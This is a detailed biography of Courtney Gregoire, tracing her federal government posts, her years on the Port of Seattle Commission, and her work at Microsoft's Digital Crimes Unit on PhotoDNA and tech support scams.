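# Courtney Gregoire: a professional biography

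## Legal education and work in the federal government

Courtney Gregoire is an American lawyer and a former Chief Digital Safety Officer of Microsoft, where she was responsible for the company's strategy for reducing harm to users from illegal and harmful online content. She worked in the Clinton White House as a student and joined a law firm in Washington, D.C., after law school. She was on Senator Maria Cantwell's staff in 2007 and 2008, and held several posts in the U.S. Department of Commerce from 2009. Microsoft hired her as an attorney in 2012. From 2013 she also sat on the Port of Seattle Commission, the five-member elected board that governs Seattle-Tacoma International Airport and the city's public seaport. At Microsoft she later joined the Digital Crimes Unit, which fights cybercrime, and then became Chief Digital Safety Officer. GeekWire reported in 2026 that Microsoft had promoted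 Mike Jackson to that job.

Most accounts of her years in government are institutional biographies, short career summaries published by an employer, conference or board, usually with text from the person's own office. Examples are *Courtney Gregoire* from the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), *Ms. Courtney Gregoire* from the Internet Governance Forum, and the speaker page of the Eradicate Hate Global Summit. They describe her federal posts in almost identical words, so they count as one source. They give no dates for those posts and leave out the job that first took her into the Commerce Department. GIFCT dates her time on the port commission from 2012, the year before the commission chose her. These biographies are fair evidence of the titles she has held, but poor evidence of when she held them or what the work was. Newspaper reports from the time confirm her job with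 Cantwell and her arrival at Commerce, and government documents confirm her post at the National Export Initiative, the Obama administration's programme to increase US exports. The evidence for her term as deputy chief of staff at Commerce is later and thinner.

### Education and first jobs

Gregoire earned her first degree at Willamette University in Salem, Oregon. She majored in politics and was in the class of 2001, according to the university's alumni profile *Gregoire '01 credits Willamette for 'helping lead her down a great path'* (2015). She was student body president and a member of the debate team. She graduated magna cum laude and Phi Beta Kappa, a national honour society, according to the International Trade Administration's *ITA Staffs Up to Execute the National Export Initiative* (2010), a press release on one of her later appointments.

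Gregoire got her first government job while interning at the White House as a sophomore, towards the end of the Clinton administration. A policy assistant left at short notice, and an administrative assistant recommended Gregoire, who had often offered to help with copying and filing, for the full-time, paid position. The job was in the Domestic Policy Council, the White House office that coordinates domestic policy, according to the International Trade Administration. The following year she returned to Willamette and won a Truman Scholarship, a national award for college juniors who intend to work in public service. It was then worth up to $30,000 in tuition aid, which she used for law school.

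The government release, several newspapers and the institutional biographies all credit Gregoire with a Harvard law degree, but none includes the year. She had the degree by August 2007, when the Associated Press described her as a graduate.

She began her legal career in the Washington, D.C., office of Preston Gates, a Seattle firm, where she advised international companies on legislation and regulation. Preston Gates later became part of K&L Gates, the name her biographies use. Her start date is also missing from the record.

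### Legislative director and counsel to Senator Cantwell

Gregoire left the firm in February 2007 to work for Cantwell, a Democrat who represents Washington state in the Senate. The month comes from an August 2007 Associated Press report, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Gregoire daughter to wed next summer*. Personal news prompted the report, but it has the clearest description of her Senate job. She was Cantwell's in-house attorney, and she also oversaw the senator's legislative agenda and the work of the policy aides.

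Newspapers in 2007 and 2008 called her legislative director and general counsel. From 2009, her title was usually given as legislative director and chief counsel. Both titles refer to the same post, and there is no sign that her duties changed.

On 9 August 2008, The Herald's *Gregoire's daughter marries at Governor's Mansion* (2008) reported that she was leaving Cantwell's staff and moving back to Seattle without another job arranged. "I'm not quite sure what I'm going to do," she told the paper.

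This also settles the year of a short item in Seattle Weekly (2008), which says she returned from Washington, D.C., in August and then campaigned with her mother, Governor Christine Gregoire. The paper published it on 7 October 2008, a month before the governor stood for re-election. It put Courtney Gregoire's time with Cantwell at 18 months, which matches a start in February 2007 and an end in August 2008. The paper also reported that she made the appeal for support at a September fundraiser at the Century Ballroom. It is unclear whether she had a formal position or a salary on the campaign. In an update to the item, the paper acknowledged that her departure from the Senate was old news, so the October date does not indicate when she left.

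The campaign therefore came after she had resigned from her first federal job and seven months before anyone reported her second. There is no record of what she did between the election in November 2008 and the following May.

### Director of legislative affairs at the Commerce Department

Gregoire's first post at Commerce was director of legislative affairs, which covers the department's dealings with Congress. The Herald's *Locke names Courtney Gregoire his legislative director* (2009) reported the appointment on 5 May 2009. Commerce Secretary Gary Locke announced other appointments the same day, including a deputy assistant secretary for legislative and intergovernmental affairs, so Gregoire was one of several people handling the department's relations with elected officials.

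The appointment drew some criticism. Locke had preceded Gregoire's mother, Christine, as governor of Washington, and Jonathan Martin of Politico included Courtney Gregoire in a list of relatives of well-connected Democrats who had received posts under Obama. Seattle Met's *Afternoon Fizz* (2009) quoted Martin's complaint and defended her ability. The quoted passage described a pattern of appointments and offered no evidence of how Locke chose her. She had spent a year and a half running a senator's legislative work, which was roughly the congressional side of her new job.

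She worked in legislative affairs for just under a year. The institutional biographies omit this post, and without the newspaper reports she would appear to have gone straight from the Senate to the export programme.

### Director of the National Export Initiative

President Obama announced the National Export Initiative in his State of the Union address in January 2010 and established it in March through The White House's *Executive Order 13534*. The goal was to double US exports in five years, which requires growth of almost 15 per cent a year. A White House fact sheet, which The American Presidency Project (2010) reproduces, added a second target of two million jobs. The Export Promotion Cabinet's *Report to the President on the National Export Initiative* (2010) put the export target at $3.14 trillion by 2015, up from $1.57 trillion in 2009.

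The Export Promotion Cabinet was the body that Obama put in charge. It had fourteen named members at the start, including the secretaries of State, the Treasury, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor, the US Trade Representative, and the heads of the Export-Import Bank and the Small Business Administration. The order had eight priorities:

- exports by small and medium-sized companies;
- existing federal help for exporters;
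- trade missions, in which officials take groups of companies abroad to meet buyers;
- commercial advocacy, or government support for US firms competing for foreign contracts;
- export credit;
- more balanced growth in the world economy;
- the removal of trade barriers;
- exports of services.

Several of these were assigned to specific officials. The Commerce Secretary was responsible for trade missions, the president of the Export-Import Bank for credit for smaller exporters, and the Trade Representative for trade barriers. The members had 180 days to give Obama a joint plan, and they delivered it in September 2010.

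The order did not provide for a director. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that helps US companies sell abroad, created the position a few weeks later. Gregoire started on 26 April 2010, and the agency announced her appointment two days later. Cornfield (2010) reported it in The Herald in May, in *There is already a Gregoire in the Obama Administration*. The agency said her task was to "coordinate and direct the department's efforts", and Bedell, in *Obama Administration Continues Export Drive*, described her as answerable to the International Trade Administration. Her later biographies call her "Director of the National Export Initiative for President Obama", which gives the title correctly but could mislead readers about its scope. She coordinated the Commerce Department's part of the programme, which was large, but the Export Promotion Cabinet was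 responsible for the whole.

Her speech in Seattle on 22 June 2010, two months into the job, gives the clearest account of the department's plan. In *The National Export Initiative*, Gregoire (2010) told a joint session of state legislative committees that only one per cent of small and medium-sized US businesses exported, and that 58 per cent of those sold to a single foreign market. The agency therefore focused on firms that already exported a little and could be persuaded to try a second or third country. To find them, it worked with UPS, FedEx and the US Postal Service, which searched their customer files for clients who shipped regularly to one foreign market and told them what help the government offered.

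A company that took up the offer could get advice on the market, introductions to buyers, and help with foreign regulations. Her example was 3Tier, a small Seattle company that had joined a clean energy trade mission to India the year before. The agency briefed it on demand for its services, introduced it to business and government contacts, and advised it on hiring staff and finding local lawyers. 3Tier opened an office in Bangalore and made first sales of $255,000. The agency was also running seminars where exporters met local bankers, and had already held them in Miami, New York and Houston. It was recruiting more foreign buyers to attend American trade shows as well. If a foreign customs office or regulator held up a sale, the agency's staff would take up the case.

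Much of this was the ordinary work of an agency with 2,100 employees, and the speech, a public presentation of the programme, does not separate her contribution from theirs. The Willamette University profile is retrospective and friendly, but it describes her own work more specifically. She approached small and medium-sized companies directly, set up export seminars with ports and other organisations, and travelled abroad to compare methods and address trade barriers. Interviewed by Angell in *Someone You Should Know*, she recalled that the work had taken her to dozens of ports in the United States and overseas.

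In June 2010 she told the legislators that the president's budget for the next fiscal year included an extra $78.5 million for the agency's share of the initiative. According to Willamette's profile, she never got the increase from Congress and relied instead on other federal agencies and private companies.

The September 2010 plan reported that since January the Commerce Department had coordinated 20 trade missions to 25 countries, involving more than 250 companies, and had brought nearly 8,800 foreign buyers to US trade shows. It had also helped more than 3,000 companies make a new export sale. Exports in the first half of 2010 were 18 per cent higher than in the first half of 2009. These figures do not measure Gregoire's performance, because the counts begin almost four months before she took the job and the 18 per cent rise is measured from the depths of a recession. The Export Promotion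 Cabinet itself called a return to strong global growth "the most important thing that can happen" for the target.

She was still director on 22 March 2011, when she introduced herself by that title in a speech at a conference of port authorities in Washington, D.C. (Gregoire, 2011, *"Washington People" Luncheon*). The date she left the post is unknown.

### Deputy chief of staff to the Commerce Secretary

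Gregoire's remaining federal title is the hardest to date. A Port of Seattle press release, published by Westside Seattle as *Courtney Gregoire selected to join the Port of Seattle Commission* (2013), described her as a former deputy chief of staff to Locke. The Willamette profile and the institutional biographies also list the title, but none of them gives dates for it.

Locke took office on 26 March 2009 and resigned on 1 August 2011 to become ambassador to China, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's official profile, *Gary Locke*. Gregoire joined the department in May 2009, so she can have been his deputy chief of staff only between then and his resignation. In April 2010, an International Trade Administration release meant to show her qualifications mentioned legislative affairs, Cantwell, the Clinton White House and the law firm, but not the deputy chief of staff post. It would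 be odd to omit so senior a job, so she probably took it up later. If she did so only after leaving the export programme in late March 2011, she served Locke for little more than four months. She may equally have held both positions at once.

Gregoire's duties have to be inferred from those of others in the Secretary's office. Ellen Moran, Locke's chief of staff, told the U.S. Department of Commerce (2011) that she ran the office, managed Locke's workload and the departmental staff, and saw that the department carried out his priorities. A deputy would have shared in that work. Under a later Secretary, Penny Pritzker, two deputies divided the role from October 2013. One handled relations inside the department (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Theodore LeCompte, Deputy Chief of Staff to the Secretary*), the other dealt with people outside it (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Stephanie Valencia*),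 and both worked on strategic planning. It is not known whether Locke's office split the work in the same way, or which part Gregoire did.

KUOW's *Daughter of Former Washington Governor Tapped as New Port Commissioner* (2013) reported that she spent three years at Commerce, in what she described as several leadership positions, and Willamette reported that she spent nearly three years in the administration. Counted from May 2009, both figures suggest that she left in early 2012, the year Microsoft offered her a job and she returned to Seattle. Locke had left the department several months earlier, and her title after his departure is uncertain.

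## Election to the Port of Seattle Commission and other local offices

After she returned to Seattle and joined Microsoft in 2012, Gregoire took on two part-time public offices. Her mother, who was in her last months as governor, appointed her to the board of the city's community colleges in October 2012. The Port of Seattle Commission chose her for a vacant seat in March 2013, and she won two elections to keep it, serving until 2019. These years are better documented than her federal posts because the port publishes minutes that list each commissioner's votes.

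### Trustee of the Seattle Community Colleges

Governor Christine Gregoire made the appointment on 29 October 2012, and the college district announced it three weeks later. The board had five members and met 11 times a year, according to the Washington State Office of the Governor's *Public Member Report by Board Position*. Its trustees were responsible for the overall policy of a district that had almost 50,000 students by 2015.

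The appointment drew criticism on the day it became public. The Stranger's *To College Board, Gregoire Appoints Gregoire* (2012) was filed under nepotism, but its complaint was that the district had left the family tie out of the biography in its press release. The article granted that Courtney Gregoire "surely has the qualifications" and said the district had not immediately answered a question about the omission. According to an Associated Press report published by KNKX, *Gregoire appoints daughter to board* (2012), the governor's spokesman, Jason Kelly, told The Seattle Times that Courtney Gregoire had "more than ample experience". His comment defended her qualifications, which The Stranger had not questioned, but did not address the governor's choice of a relative.

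Trustees normally serve five years, but Gregoire's term ran only to 30 September 2014, which suggests she was filling a vacancy. The appointment needed the state Senate's consent. In its April 2013 calendar, the Washington State Legislature (2013) listed a committee recommendation to confirm her, but the result of the full Senate's vote is unclear. Her successor, Louise Chernin, took the seat on 1 August 2015, according to GSBA's *Longtime Business and Community Leader Appointed to Seattle Colleges Board* (2015). Under Washington State Legislature rules, a trustee stays until a successor is in place, so Gregoire probably served ten months past her term.

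### Appointment to the port commission

Besides the airport, the port's property includes container terminals, marinas, waterfront parks, industrial land and Fishermen's Terminal. The commissioners set policy and choose the chief executive, as Gregoire explained to Angell. They do not run the port from day to day. Voters across King County elect all five commissioners to four-year terms, according to Naylor Network's *Seattle*, a report on Gregoire's appointment.

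In 2013 port commissioners earned $6,000 a year, with benefits, so most would have needed another income. The commission was considering a raise to about $42,106, the salary of a state legislator, to attract more candidates. Alec Fisken, a former commissioner, told KUOW that Gregoire should get used to the limits of the post. He said commissioners had little time for the job and almost no pay, so they never got far in understanding how the port worked.

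The vacancy arose because Gael Tarleton won a seat in the state Legislature in November 2012. The commission chose her immediate replacement itself, after taking applications, drawing up a list of finalists and hearing from them in public. Tom Albro, its president, said it would use the same process to fill a second vacancy, left by Rob Holland. The port's published rules for Holland's seat required applicants to live and be registered to vote in King County. New applicants could address the commissioners for three minutes or send a written statement, and commission staff checked the finalists' backgrounds and references. The applications were public records.

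The port's announcement, which Westside Seattle published on 6 March, listed her work on the National Export Initiative first among her qualifications. It did not give a vote count or name the other finalists. The commission had made its choice by 5 March, the date of Seattle City Council's *Congratulations to newly-appointed Port Commissioner Courtney Gregoire* (2013). She then took the oath, as the Associated Press reported in The Spokesman-Review's *Younger Gregoire sworn in to port commission*. News reports again noted who her mother was, but her mother had left office by then and the commissioners made the decision.

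### The elections of 2013 and 2015

Gregoire served her first eight months on the commission by appointment. Her later biographies mention her election but not the appointment. She had to run in November 2013 to keep her seat, Position 2. She won 360,851 votes (83.6 per cent) to John Naubert's 67,632 (15.7 per cent), according to The Seattle Times' *2013 General Election results* (2013).

That victory gave her two years in office instead of the usual four, because she had won only the remainder of Tarleton's term. The port had said when it appointed her that the November winner of Holland's seat would serve four years and the winner of Tarleton's would serve only until 2015.

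She therefore ran again in 2015. She took 82.85 per cent of the vote in the August primary, according to King County's *August 4, 2015 Primary and Special Election* (2015). In November she won a full term with 342,925 votes, or 85.63 per cent, according to the official results in King County's *November 3, 2015 General and Special Election* (2015). Her opponent, who goes by the single name Goodspaceguy, received 55,242, or 13.79 per cent. Turnout was 39 per cent. Fred Felleman won the other port seat on the ballot that day with less than 58 per cent. Gregoire never faced a close race, so the size of her majorities is weak evidence of what voters thought of her work at the port.

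### Offices on the commission and departure

The commission elects its officers every January. Gregoire was co-president with Stephanie Bowman in 2014, less than a year after joining the commission, and again in 2015, according to the Port of Seattle's *Bowman, Gregoire Re-elected Commission Co-Presidents for 2015* (2015). The second vote was four to none, with one commissioner absent.

Gregoire moved down to assistant secretary in 2016, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Port of Seattle Welcomes New Commissioner* (2016). The Port announced her as vice president for 2017 (Port of Seattle, 2017) and president for 2018 (Port of Seattle, 2018). She was not among the officers in the Port of Seattle's *Port Elects Officers for 2019* (2019), which listed Bowman as president.

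On 5 April 2019 Gregoire announced that she would not seek another term. In a statement in West Seattle Blog's *ELECTION 2019* (2019), she said she was "looking for other options to continue to serve the public". Northwest Asian Weekly's *Attention APIs, POCs, you could be a Port of Seattle commissioner* (2019) reported that her term would expire at the end of the year, though it also called her the commission's president, a post she had already given up. Port of Seattle's *Commission Defends Economic Equity and Future Transportation Investment by Endorsing Initiative 1000* (2019) still listed her as a commissioner in late October. She served for almost seven years, including her months as an appointee.

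### Main decisions of her years

In August 2014, during Gregoire's first year as co-president, the commission made one of its largest decisions when it chose Ted Fick, a manufacturing and transport executive, to run the port. A year later she told a business audience that Fick had hired five new executives in five months. By 2017 Fick had resigned in controversy, and KING 5's *Port of Seattle Commissioner Albro not seeking re-election* reported that the commission had approved pay rises for him and hundreds of other employees. It is unclear how Gregoire voted on the pay rises.

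The other decision was to put the port's marine cargo terminals under joint management with those of the Port of Tacoma, a neighbour and competitor, as the Northwest Seaport Alliance. Each port kept its own commission and property, and the two commissions governed the alliance together. Seattle's airport, cruise, fishing and real estate businesses stayed outside it. Gregoire called the arrangement "a marriage, not a merger" in a speech to the West Seattle Chamber of Commerce, printed in Westside Seattle's *Gregoire* (2015). The two ports joined because of competition from other ports. By sharing terminals, they could fill more of their capacity and afford the equipment that very large container ships need. Her vote is on record for one step towards the alliance, an extension of the ports' preliminary agreement, which all five Seattle commissioners approved in March 2015.

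In July 2014 the commission also set pay and training standards for about 3,500 workers who support airfield operations, but litigation delayed the policy. In August 2015 the state Supreme Court ruled that the City of SeaTac's $15 minimum wage applied at the airport, and Gregoire said the port was working with its tenants to help them comply.

The commission's other business was less contentious. In August 2015 the port signed a 15-year lease with Norwegian Cruise Line for the Pier 66 terminal, and the two shared the cost of $30 million in improvements. The commission authorised $2 billion of airport projects in 2016. In November 2018, during her year as president, it approved a funding plan for what the port called its largest maritime investment in a generation.

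These were collective decisions, and most accounts of them come from the port. Less is recorded about her own part. In March 2015 she proposed removing a sentence from a resolution on paid leave for senior staff. The sentence would have let an individual's employment contract override the port's general rules on salaries and benefits. Her colleagues agreed without objection. She also told Angell that she had pushed for private nursing rooms at the airport and for longer paid parental leave, which the port extended to all its employees.

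### The Terminal 5 lease

The hardest dispute of these years was over temporarily leasing Terminal 5, a container terminal where the port had stopped handling cargo in order to rebuild the dock for larger ships. Leaving it empty cost about $1.6 million a year. Port staff proposed leasing it for two years, with options to extend, to Foss Maritime, a shipping services company that would berth and supply Royal Dutch Shell's Arctic drilling fleet there.

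Gregoire chaired the public discussion on 13 January 2015, less than a week after Foss's contract with Shell became public. The Stranger's *How Seattle Agreed to Stash a Climate Bomb in Its Seaport* reports that a nondisclosure agreement had bound commissioners through 2014. Albro later said the agreement had seemed ordinary at the time. Foss's chief executive, Paul Stevens, wanted an answer within two days and said the work would otherwise go to Dutch Harbor in Alaska.

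Unions and maritime businesses supported the lease for its jobs and revenue. Three commissioners sided with them. John Creighton argued that a refusal would not stop Arctic drilling and would discourage the maritime industry, Bowman pointed out that the lease was short, and Bill Bryant cited the jobs at stake. Environmental groups objected to Arctic oil and to Shell's safety record. Albro doubted that King County residents would keep supporting the port's growth plans if Seattle became the home port for Shell's exploration. There was also a commercial concern that the rebuilding of the terminal could fall behind if Shell pressed to stay longer.

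Gregoire, like Albro, spoke against the lease. She asked whether anyone had reviewed its environmental effects, and the deputy chief executive replied that he did not expect the law to require an additional review. She rejected the view that the lease was routine business outside the commission's concern. Westside Seattle reported that she told the meeting commissioners were "responsible for stewarding our public office for the public good". She also complained that the speed and confidentiality expected in business had left little room for public debate, but said that the commission should not make a rule of scrutinizing every lease this closely.

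The commissioners did not vote, though Westside Seattle called the outcome a 3 to 2 decision. According to Port of Seattle's *Approved Minutes Commission Special Meeting January 13, 2015* (2015), Albro moved that any temporary use of the terminal require the commission's approval, but nobody seconded the motion. Bryant and Gregoire then observed that three commissioners had spoken in favour of letting Fick sign the lease and two against. Fick signed a letter of understanding with Foss that day and the lease itself on 9 February.

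Opponents of the lease disagreed about how much credit she deserved. Sightline Institute, a think tank that campaigned against the project, praised her and Albro in *It's Accountability Time for Seattle Port Commissioners* (2015) for trying to put it on hold. The Stranger's *Seattle Port CEO Quietly Signed Off on Two-Year Shell Sub-Lease This Week* (2015) suggested that all five commissioners, including Gregoire, had found it convenient to avoid a recorded vote. She replied by email, "This is the wrong project for the Port of Seattle." Her statements at the meeting and afterwards make her opposition clear, but she did not second the one motion that would have given the commission a formal say.

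Environmental groups sued to cancel the lease. Earthjustice's *Complaint for Writ of Review Seeking Vacatur of Port of Seattle Lease* named every commissioner in an official capacity, so Gregoire became a defendant even though she had opposed the lease.

Her recorded vote came on 24 March, when the commission considered limits on the lease. By then the choice was no longer simply whether to have Foss as a tenant, since breaking a signed contract carried legal and business risks. Two dozen people spoke against the lease that afternoon and 19 for it, nine of them from Foss or its parent company, Saltchuk. All five commissioners voted for the motion, according to Port of Seattle's *Approved Minutes Commission Regular Meeting March 24, 2015* (2015). It had three main effects:

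- the commission, and not the chief executive, would decide on any extension, expansion, sublease or change of use, and on what to do if Foss defaulted;
- Fick had to see that Foss left after two years unless the commission publicly decided otherwise;
- future leases of significant public interest would need at least 30 days of public comment and finished environmental reviews before they reached the commission.

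The motion left Foss in place. Supporters and opponents of the lease all voted for it, so Gregoire's vote shows her agreement on oversight but not her view of Shell.

In May the City of Seattle ruled that mooring Shell's drilling rig was not a permitted use of a cargo terminal. On 12 May the commission voted 3 to 1 to notify Foss and ask for a delay, and then 4 to 0 to appeal the ruling, which it thought could threaten other long-standing work at its terminals. Gregoire was absent for health reasons, according to Port of Seattle's *Approved Minutes Commission Regular Meeting May 12, 2015* (2015). Someone read out a statement from her, but the minutes do not include its text, so her position on the appeal is unknown. Goodspaceguy, whom she beat by more than six to one in November, spoke in support of the lease that day.

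### Holding office while working at Microsoft

Gregoire was a Microsoft lawyer throughout her elected service. Angell called that her "day job", but the port work also took up business hours. In 2019 the commission normally met at noon on three Tuesdays a month, and its January and March 2015 meetings each lasted about four hours. Until the summer of 2015 she probably also had college board meetings. Her seat on the port commission did not conflict with the state law that barred college trustees from working for the college system or sitting on a school board or another educational institution's governing board. How she arranged her hours with Microsoft is not public.

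A port that buys software may do business with a large technology company, so a commissioner who works for that company might sometimes need to recuse herself. Gregoire is not known to have done so over Microsoft. She took part in every recorded vote at the January and March 2015 meetings, and the minutes of those meetings do not mention Microsoft. Two meetings in almost seven years are too few to establish whether a conflict ever arose or how she would have handled one.

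## Microsoft lawyer and the Digital Crimes Unit

Gregoire was a Microsoft lawyer by 20 November 2012, when The Stranger quoted a college district biography that called her "an attorney with Microsoft Corp." She likely left the Commerce Department early that year and probably joined Microsoft after that.

Her first known job at Microsoft was in commercial law. In March 2013 she was supporting the company's worldwide sales group, according to the port press release in Westside Seattle. Her own caseload is not public, but in-house lawyers in such a job usually negotiate and draft contracts with customers and resellers, advise sales staff on the terms they can offer, and check deals against each country's competition and anti-bribery laws. Large companies often assign lawyers to a line of business. Under a later general counsel, Microsoft's legal department had more than 600 people, with separate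 teams for areas such as marketing and consumer sales, according to The Org's *Dev Stahlkopf*.

She had moved to the Digital Crimes Unit by December 2014, when The Register's *Microsoft fires legal salvo at phone 'tech support' scammers* (2014) and eWeek's *Microsoft Sues Tech Support Scammers* (2014) both identified her as a senior attorney there. Her biography at the Internet Governance Forum says she led the unit's work against cybercrime affecting vulnerable people, including children and the elderly, from 2015 to 2019. She may have joined as one of the unit's lawyers and taken charge of that work some months later, or the 2015 date may be approximate.

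### How the unit works and her place in it

The Digital Crimes Unit dates from 2008 and employs investigators, data analysts and lawyers. They start by collecting evidence from customers' complaints and from what Microsoft can see of criminal activity online. Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit* describes three ways of using that evidence:

- The unit can refer a case to the police or prosecutors, who have powers of search and arrest that a company lacks.
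- It can bring a civil suit, in which Microsoft asks a court to stop the conduct or award compensation.
- It can use technical measures to disrupt the systems that criminals depend on.

Gregoire led one part of this work. David Finn was executive director of the whole unit in October 2015. That month, Microsoft sent him to testify at a Senate committee hearing on tech support scams (Microsoft, 2015), although the subject fell within Gregoire's area. Richard Boscovich, a former federal prosecutor, leads the unit's litigation and disruption strategy, according to Microsoft's *DCU law fighting cybercrime*. It is unclear how many people worked for Gregoire.

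Gregoire was still a senior attorney in April 2016, according to the note introducing her guest post for Thorn, a child protection charity, but had become an assistant general counsel by September 2018. Angell also gave her the later title in an undated interview from after Gregoire's re-election to the port commission in November 2015.

Microsoft's website now lists Gregoire as Chief Digital Safety Officer beside posts from December 2015, May 2017 and December 2017. She did not have that title in April 2016, and in November 2018 Dark Reading's *39 Arrested in Tech Support Scam Crackdown* still called her assistant general counsel of the Digital Crimes Unit. The site has evidently put her later title on her older posts, so the bylines cannot be used to date her promotion.

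The posts are still the fullest account of the unit's work in her area, but they are company announcements, and her name on one does not mean she did the work it describes. Press coverage adds less than it might appear to. For example, The Register's long quotation from her in December 2014 matches Microsoft's post word for word.

### PhotoDNA

The post of 18 December 2015 announced an update to PhotoDNA, software that finds copies of known child sexual abuse images. Microsoft had developed it with Dartmouth College in 2009 because the same pictures kept circulating, a problem familiar to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of such material. Companies could already detect exact copies, but resizing a picture or making a small mark on it defeated that check.

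Microsoft (2015) explained the matching process in the post, and Microsoft's *Tackling Proliferation of Child Abuse Material with PhotoDNA* (2013) adds the detail about resizing. It works as follows:

1. The software converts a picture to black and white and changes it to a standard size.
2. It divides the picture into a grid of small squares.
3. It gives each square a number that represents its shading. Together the numbers form a "hash", or signature, of the picture.
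4. It compares that signature with a list of signatures of known illegal images. NCMEC makes the list from the worst of the images that internet companies have reported to its CyberTipline.
5. If two signatures match, the company can remove the picture and report it.

A resized or slightly marked copy keeps much the same pattern of light and dark, so its signature still matches. But the method can find only copies of pictures that someone has already identified. A new abuse image will pass through until a person has reviewed it and added its signature to the list.

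Microsoft also said the design protected privacy. According to the December 2015 post, the program "doesn't look at images or scan photos". That is true only in a narrow sense, because the software has to process every picture to calculate its signature. But it does not recognise faces or work out what a picture shows, and it compares only numbers. In *Microsoft’s PhotoDNA*, her post for Thorn, Gregoire (2016) added that nobody could use a signature to recreate the original photo.

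The update kept this basic method but made it faster. Calculating signatures became up to four times as fast, and comparing them with the list became 10 to 20 times as fast. The headline's figure for detection, "up to 20 times faster", applied only to the comparison. Each upload needs both steps, so the whole process would have sped up by less.

The other change was that Microsoft offered the software for Linux and OS X for the first time, with support for C#, C++ and Python. This mattered to internet companies that ran their services on Linux. Microsoft had already introduced a cloud version, which spared smaller companies the cost of installing and maintaining the software themselves. The December post dates the announcement of that service to March 2015, while Gregoire's Thorn post dates its addition to December 2014.

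More than 70 companies and organisations were using PhotoDNA when Microsoft promoted the cloud version, and more than 100 companies were using it by the end of 2015. Kik, a chat network popular with teenagers, used it to check profile photos as users uploaded them. If Kik found a match, it removed the picture, reported it to law enforcement and closed the account. Gregoire wrote that the industry had used PhotoDNA to disrupt the distribution of more than four million images in 2015, four times as many as in 2014. The increase is probably due in part to more companies using the tool, and it does not show whether the total amount of abuse material online was falling.

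PhotoDNA was about three years old when Gregoire joined Microsoft. In its feature on the PhotoDNA cloud service, Microsoft credited Larry Zitnick, a researcher, with helping to develop the technology at the start, and Federico Gomez Suarez, a project manager, with six years' work on it. In the same article, Gregoire advocated for many more companies to adopt it. Her biographies also list a seat on the board of the International Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which advised Microsoft on PhotoDNA, but don't say when she held it.

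The December 2015 post had listed video as work still to be done. By September 2018 Microsoft was offering PhotoDNA for Video for free. The software picks key frames from a video and makes a signature for each, so a single matching frame is enough to find an illegal clip hidden inside a cartoon or home movie. In Microsoft's *How PhotoDNA for Video is being used to fight online child exploitation* (2018), Gregoire said the company had considered developing new technology and had tested other tools before deciding that the existing method would work.

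The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that takes reports of abuse material, had been using the video version since 2017. Finding the illegal part of a video had sometimes taken its analysts between 30 minutes and several hours, but now often took only a minute or two. Demand for such a tool was growing quickly, as the number of suspected abuse videos reported to NCMEC rose from 312,000 in 2015 to 3.5 million in 2017.

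### Tech support scams

Most of the other posts under Gregoire's name concern tech support fraud. A scammer phones the victim, or gets the victim to call a number in a pop-up warning, and says there is a problem with their computer. The scammer claims to work for Microsoft or another well-known company and asks for remote access to the machine. Once connected, the scammer pretends to find a problem and charges to fix it, typically between $150 and $499. The victim may also end up with malicious software on the computer.

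In Microsoft's *The fight against tech support scams*, from May 2017, Gregoire described the people involved besides the scammers who spoke to victims by phone: marketers who sold lists of potential victims, developers who wrote fake diagnostic tools, and payment processors who hid where the money went.

Microsoft filed the unit's first major lawsuit over the fraud in December 2014, against Omnitech Support, a California business. Microsoft (2014) announced it in a post that eWeek attributed to Gregoire. Investigators had called Omnitech and given an operator remote access to a computer. According to The Register, the operator pointed to normal files as evidence of an infection, charged $249.99 to remove it, and then charged another $610 to "fine tune" the machine with free tools, including one made by Microsoft. Microsoft also alleged that Omnitech had installed a program on some customers'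 computers that could steal passwords. Although the customers had lost the money, Microsoft could sue on its own account because it argued that Omnitech had misused Microsoft's trademarks to win their trust.

#### Complaints and surveys

Microsoft said it had received 65,000 complaints about these scams between May and December 2014, and 180,000 between May 2014 and October 2015. In the post of 11 December 2017, Microsoft (2017) put the number at more than 300,000 since 2015. These totals cover periods of different lengths, and each works out at roughly 9,000 or 10,000 complaints a month, close to the average of 10,000 that Gregoire gave in May 2017. The rate of complaints to Microsoft therefore seems to have changed little in three years, even though the totals rose.

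Estimates of the money lost vary much more. The December 2017 post cited an FBI figure of nearly $8 million for 2016. Two years earlier, Microsoft had put the annual cost in America at $1.5 billion, based on 3.3 million victims losing an average of $454 each. The FBI's figure covers only reported losses, and many victims never report the fraud or even realise it happened. That explains some of the gap, but Microsoft's figure is an estimate that depends heavily on the assumed number of victims.

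The posts also cited two surveys that asked consumers in several countries about their experience of the scam. In the 2016 survey, two out of three people had encountered it in the previous 12 months. Microsoft reported that one in five had lost money, but it is unclear whether that meant one in five of everyone surveyed or of those who had encountered the scam. In 2018, three out of five had encountered it, which Microsoft's *New breakthroughs in combatting tech support scams* (2018) described as a five-point fall.

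Microsoft did not say in these posts how many people it surveyed, which countries they lived in, how it chose them, or whether seeing a pop-up and closing it counted as experiencing a scam. Without those details, the five-point fall is weak evidence that the problem was shrinking.

#### Police action

The November 2018 post reported that on 27 and 28 November, more than 100 police officers from Gurgaon and Noida, two cities near Delhi, raided 16 call centres that Microsoft had identified, and arrested 39 people. The callers had claimed to represent companies including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Dell and HP. Microsoft had received over 7,000 reports from victims of these call centres, in more than 15 countries. Six weeks earlier, acting on a complaint from Microsoft, police in Delhi had raided ten other call centres, arrested 24 people and seized call scripts, recordings and customer records.

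These cases began with reports that customers sent to Microsoft. A single complaint rarely gives the police enough to act on, so the unit's analysts grouped complaints that appeared to involve the same operation. They also collected data from about 150,000 suspicious pop-ups a day and used machine learning to identify those connected with tech support fraud. The unit could then give the police a list of places to investigate.

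American authorities had taken similar action in May 2017, when the Federal Trade Commission and its partners announced 16 civil and criminal cases. In one, prosecutors charged seven people over a Florida operation that had taken more than $25 million from over 40,000 victims. Gregoire wrote that the unit had targeted several of the fraudsters involved.

The fraud continued after the Indian raids. In May 2025, several years after Gregoire left the unit, India's Central Bureau of Investigation raided 19 locations in an operation against fraud networks, including one that impersonated Microsoft and targeted older people in Japan, according to Microsoft's *Cross-border collaboration* (2025).

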